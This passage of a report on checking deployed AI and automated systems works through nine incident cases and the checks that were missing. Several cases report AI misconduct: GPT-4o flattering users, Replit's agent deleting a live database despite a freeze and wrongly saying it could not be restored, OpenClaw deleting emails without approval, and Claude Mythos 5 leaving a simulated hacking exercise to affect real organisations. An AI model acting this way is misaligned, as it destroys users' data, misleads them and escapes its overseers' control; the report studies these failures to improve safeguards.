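The retailer can rerun the same cases every week to detect unannounced changes. Some answers will differ by chance, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. Suppose that 2% of 200 cases normally differ, which is four a week. Ten or more would then differ by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks, so ten is a reasonable alarm level. If an unannounced change altered 8% of the decisions, the alarm would go off more than nine times in ten. These figures assume that the cases vary independently.

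The deployer has to do all this retesting, and there is no agreement on how often. What should trigger a new evaluation and when it is safe to stop remain open questions in the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed. The US military does require its programme managers to set these triggers in advance.

Staying with an old version also carries risk. In August 2025, three years after Epic released a better sepsis model, more than 100 organisations still used the first one. Some may have had good reasons, such as the work of retraining the model and its users, but the predictions for their patients were probably worse than necessary.

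### Missing denominators and unpublished results

Most of what companies learn from monitoring never becomes public. A retailer that finds its assistant has overpaid customers gains nothing by announcing it, and a developer's contract may forbid it to discuss a customer's traffic. The hospital studies are an exception because university hospitals employ researchers who want to publish. Three of the four health systems in the second Epic study are academic centres, so small rural hospitals may get different results.

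The few published numbers often lack a denominator. A retailer's report of "twelve wrong refunds last month" could be an excellent or a terrible result, depending on whether its AI assistant issued 100 refunds or 100,000. The count also depends on how the retailer finds errors. Customers complain when the assistant refuses a refund they are owed, but hardly anyone complains about getting too much money. A retailer that counts only complaints will therefore miss most overpayments, and might conclude that the assistant is too strict when it is too generous.

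A monthly random audit is an old and fairly inexpensive remedy. Someone at the retailer picks 300 refund decisions at random, including refusals and the small refunds that no one reviews, and works out what the right decision would have been. At ten minutes each, this takes 50 hours a month. Some cases will stay unresolved, and the retailer should report these separately. If it counted them as correct, the assistant would look more accurate when reviewers investigated less.

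## Accidents and incidents traced to the check that was missing

An audit of 300 refunds gives a retailer an error rate, but it seldom explains why nobody stopped the errors earlier. Accident investigators and courts start from one failure and work back to the people who could have caught it, sometimes with legal powers to demand internal records. Of the nine cases here, three involve a person operating a weapon, an aircraft or a car, five involve chatbots or agents, and one involves driverless cars. The oldest cases don't involve language models, but they contain the most detail about how a check goes missing because investigators spent years on them.

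### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw on their screen what the system showed as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They fired and shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both of its crew. Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the computer had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The safety property that failed, not firing on friendly aircraft, belonged to the computer and its crew together.

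The Army knew that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, and assumed that its operators would make up for this. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) found that nobody had tested that assumption. The operators, meanwhile, had learned to react quickly and trust the computer. The Tornado carried identification equipment, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. Its crew assumed that this equipment was working, but it had a fault, and the cockpit probably gave no warning.

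The Army's testers could have measured how often crews caught a misclassification, and they had reason to try. Philip Coyle, who oversaw such tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that Patriot kept targeting friendly planes on the test range and would have shot them down if the missiles had been real. According to Hawley, the operators' training never included this finding. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft had faded over 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

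The British Ministry of Defence report *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors across several organisations. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the two identification signals in use. The crew followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

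The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which never came. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. The two shootdowns amount to only about one per 20,500 flights, but they made up 18% of the 11 targets that US units fired on. Even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of the shots when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

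The British commander who reviewed the accident recommended checking identification equipment by radio after take-off and changing the cockpit warning so that it covers every kind of failure. The US Army rewrote Patriot's software and tried replacing the two-person crew in the van with a larger command team. But when the new software was tested in 2006, Hawley's team again saw friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them far too often. If equipment fails such a test, the programme manager has to submit a plan to fix it. The Army's evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a similar plan for fixing problems with training.

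### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The safety property that failed was the pilots' ability to recover if MCAS activated by mistake.

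Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem at once and follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail that MCAS controlled. CBS News reports that Boeing expected a response in about four seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, accepted this assumption because its guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would act immediately. Boeing told airlines about MCAS only after the Lion Air crash, so the pilots on that flight could not have formed any assumption about it. DeFazio and Larsen, who led an inquiry in the House of Representatives, found that a preliminary design had included a cockpit alert for MCAS, but Boeing later removed the alert.

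Boeing was best placed to check the assumption, and it did run a test. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigation board (NTSB), reports that Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the false sensor reading behind the movement. In the real failure, that reading also made the control column shake and triggered warnings that airspeed and altitude were unreliable. Boeing therefore used a test of the movement alone to predict how pilots would handle it among several alarms.

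DeFazio and Larsen found, however, that Boeing officials knew a pilot reaction slower than 10 seconds could be "catastrophic". According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the inquiry found that Boeing concealed such test data from the FAA.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat caught the problem in time and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, the captain then reported the warnings he had seen but not that cutting the power had saved the flight, so the next crew didn't know about that fix.

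The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. The House report, produced only by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy as well as weak FAA oversight. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee treated this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, which seems right because a manufacturer could satisfy them without testing anyone's response to the actual failure.

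Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots fuller instructions on the existing procedure. The instructions alone did not prevent a second crash. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was already pitched so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The power then seems to have come back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare both sensors. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator.

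### Tesla's Autopilot and a distracted driver, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. The safety property that failed was that Autopilot should run only where its designers intended and only while the driver is paying attention.

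McGee had no formal training, only on-screen messages and a manual on the car's touchscreen. According to the manual, the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the software also let him use it on a two-lane country road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving but also thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He had his foot on the accelerator, and a message on the display had warned him that the cruise control would not brake.

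McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up, and neither side disputed that he was better placed than Tesla to do so in the last five seconds. But Tesla had had more time to act. In three months, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car into park and then back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla had these records but didn't give him more training or significantly restrict his use. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had also recommended that six carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better, but Tesla did not respond.

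In August 2025 a jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The Express Tribune (2025) reports that the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owes about 74% of the total award. The driver, McGee, owes nothing under this verdict because he wasn't a defendant, though he had settled a separate claim.

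Tesla says that a distracted driver caused the crash and Autopilot had nothing to do with it (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign. But Judge Beth Bloom did not think McGee's admission of unsafe driving made him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). In February 2026, she refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the appeals court to reject what the Chamber sees as a new duty to install non-standard safety features.

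The main change came before the trial, when Tesla issued a recall after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla still did not confine Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for. NHTSA then opened an investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes since the repair. The jury divided the blame for one death by percentage, but did not settle who has to check that future drivers are watching the road.

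### Air Canada's chatbot, 2022

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy ruled out claims after the trip. The chatbot failed on factual accuracy, even though the correct answer was on the company's own website.

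Moffatt assumed that Air Canada's chatbot would state the airline's policy correctly. Air Canada argued that he should have followed the link in the chatbot's reply, which led to the right page. Only the airline was in a position to compare the chatbot's answers with its policy, and it could have done so by asking the chatbot a few dozen questions about its published policies.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, and it rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada gave no information about the kind of chatbot it used, so the decision doesn't establish who built it or whether anyone had tested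 it. The airline had told Moffatt that it would update the chatbot, which would fix one answer, but the decision did not require it to test the others.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. It violated the safety property that a model should not agree with users merely to please them, a failure researchers call sycophancy.

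OpenAI assumed that good results on its usual tests and approval from users meant the model was ready. It had also begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. Users had no say in the change because ChatGPT updated automatically.

OpenAI trained the model, ran the product and could withdraw the update, so no handoff between companies got in the way. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week after the release, it described which checks the update had been through:

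| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on trials by experienced testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy in the release process | None |

OpenAI went ahead with the release because the numbers were favourable, despite a few testers' unease. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the numbers look good, and to announce small updates too. The user trial is the most instructive part, because a flattering model will tend to do well when judged by the people it flatters.

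### Replit's agent and a live database, 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. This limit on what the system may do is a safety property, and it failed when the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

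Lemkin assumed his instruction would be enough to stop the agent. Replit's product let the agent work directly on live data, which is safe only if the agent always obeys. The developer of the underlying model could test obedience in general, but did not control which databases Replit connected. Replit could have tried to make its agent delete a live database in a test account, and would have discovered that only the agent's compliance prevented the deletion.

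No official body investigated, so the public account comes from Lemkin's posts and from Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, who called the deletion unacceptable. The agent had also wrongly told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent can plan without changing code.

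### Two agent incidents of 2026

Summer Yue works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she described on social media how OpenClaw, open-source agent software running on her own computer, had started deleting her emails. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. This instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation, which removed the instruction.

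Yue had assumed that an instruction given once would last, and that a small inbox was a fair test of a large one. The software's makers could have checked whether approval rules survive condensing, and Yue could have tried the agent on a copy of her real inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Two of the eight properties, acceptable behaviour over long conversations and the ability to stop, therefore failed within minutes of each other. Her posts are the only first-hand account. She called it a beginner's mistake, but the software was also at fault, since a rule about approval shouldn't depend on how much else the agent has read.

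The second incident occurred during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, when Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated network and affected real organisations. Internet access was on and the usual safeguards were off, so keeping the exercise inside the simulation depended heavily on the model's own behaviour. The institute was acting as an evaluator, but by connecting a model to tools and the outside world it was also doing a deployer's job, which requires a deployer's checks. It could have checked before the first run whether real addresses were reachable. The institute now turns internet access off by default, so network settings enforce the boundary.

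### Waymo's cars in a closed construction zone

Waymo develops the driving software for its driverless taxis, runs the service and monitors the cars, so it meets all three conditions of ownership. There is no driver or separate deployer to blame. Its cars should not enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction, but in the autumn of 2026 several did, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

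California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the two recalls still had no fix at the end of November.

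Because Waymo was the sole owner, nobody had to work out whose fault it was, and one company could withdraw every car from every freeway. Ownership also gave Waymo the means to check how its cars behave at closures, but it didn't ensure that they behaved properly. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but an average like that can hide a rare situation that the software handles badly.

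### The cases by missing check

| Missing check | Case | Who could have made it | What they relied on instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do operators catch the machine's errors in realistic conditions? | Patriot | US Army testers | Crews whom the Army had trained to trust the computer |
| The same | 737 MAX | Boeing and the FAA | A simulator test without the alarms |
| Does the system run only where and while it is safe? | Tesla Autopilot | Tesla | Warnings on the screen and in the manual |
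| Does anything besides an instruction prevent a forbidden action? | Replit | Replit | The agent's obedience |
| The same | OpenClaw inbox | The software's makers and the user | An instruction that had worked on a small inbox |
| The same | UK hacking exercise | The institute | The model staying within the exercise |
| Do answers match the company's policy? | Air Canada | Air Canada | A link to the correct page |
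| Does the model flatter users? | GPT-4o | OpenAI | General tests and users' approval |
| Do the cars stay out of closed freeway lanes? | Waymo | Waymo | Not public |

Most of these organisations had a warning, a rule or a test that resembled the missing check closely enough to make that check seem unnecessary. Boeing's simulator session is the clearest example. If a reviewer had asked whether anyone had tested the pilots' response, the truthful answer would have been yes.

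In four of the nine cases, an organisation already had evidence of the problem. The Army had results from the test range, Boeing had data on slow reactions, Tesla had the 23 strikeouts, and OpenAI had testers who were uneasy. The evidence either didn't reach people who could act on it, or reached them but was outweighed by a schedule, a better-looking number or a reluctance to restrict customers.

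Assigning responsibility for a check would not have helped much where someone already had it. Boeing had to show the FAA that its design was safe, and OpenAI had nobody else to test its update. Waymo and Air Canada were also clearly responsible for verifying the properties that failed. In such cases, a second party that can demand to see the test matters more than a clearer division of duties. Replit and OpenClaw are better examples of a gap in responsibility, because the user thought the software enforced the rule when it actually depended on the model following it.

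The repairs also differed in how much they depend on people. Replit separated its databases, the UK institute closed the connection and Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors, and all three changes work even if nobody is paying attention. The Army and Tesla continued to depend more on people, and similar problems came back in both cases. This fits the advice to put the retailer's refund limit in the refund tool, but these are only a few cases, and a technical repair is also easier to describe in a public statement than a change in how people work.

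### What case reports cannot show

Hindsight makes the missing check look obvious. The people who received Patriot's many test findings had to judge which ones mattered before the Tornado incident. Hawley writes that his team tried not to judge earlier work by later standards, but still concluded that the Army's specialists had missed the most important problems.

The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, but Hawley puts it at less than 10 seconds. The right remedy depends partly on which figure is correct, because a minute might be enough for a trained crew to look again. The Defense Science Board's full report might help settle the question, but it is classified.

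Which incidents become widely known depends on who reports them and whom they embarrass. Lemkin and Yue both had large audiences, and their stories embarrassed a well-known company or profession. A shopkeeper who lost a customer list in the same way would probably have written to the support desk. Outsiders also rely on companies' own accounts. Most of what they know about the GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI, which chose what to include.

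Settlements also keep evidence from the public. Fortune notes that jury trials over Tesla crashes are rare because courts often dismiss the suits or the company settles them. *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer in this case. If it had accepted, the public might never have learned about the 23 strikeouts. Some of the evidence came out only because the plaintiffs could pay to recover it. Tesla had repeatedly denied having key data from the crash, and a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it (Michigan Public, 2025).

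The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group. The nine cases in the table were chosen because each involved a missing or failed check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies let an agent work on their databases, and 900 of them have no technical barrier against deletion. In a year, nine of those 900 lose data, and so does one of the 100 companies with a barrier. Companies without a barrier then have 90% of the accidents, but the accident rate is 1% in both groups, so there is no sign that the barrier helps. Someone with only the ten accident reports couldn't calculate these rates, because the reports leave out the 990 companies that lost no data.

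Accidents that somebody prevented are also missing from the record. The Lion Air flight that landed safely is included only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. Aviation partly remedies this with confidential reporting schemes, such as the one NASA has run since 1976, in which pilots and controllers describe near misses. The retailer can similarly log each wrong refund that its staff stop and note how they spotted it. Those notes would show which information on the screen the staff use and which of the assistant's mistakes they catch only by luck.
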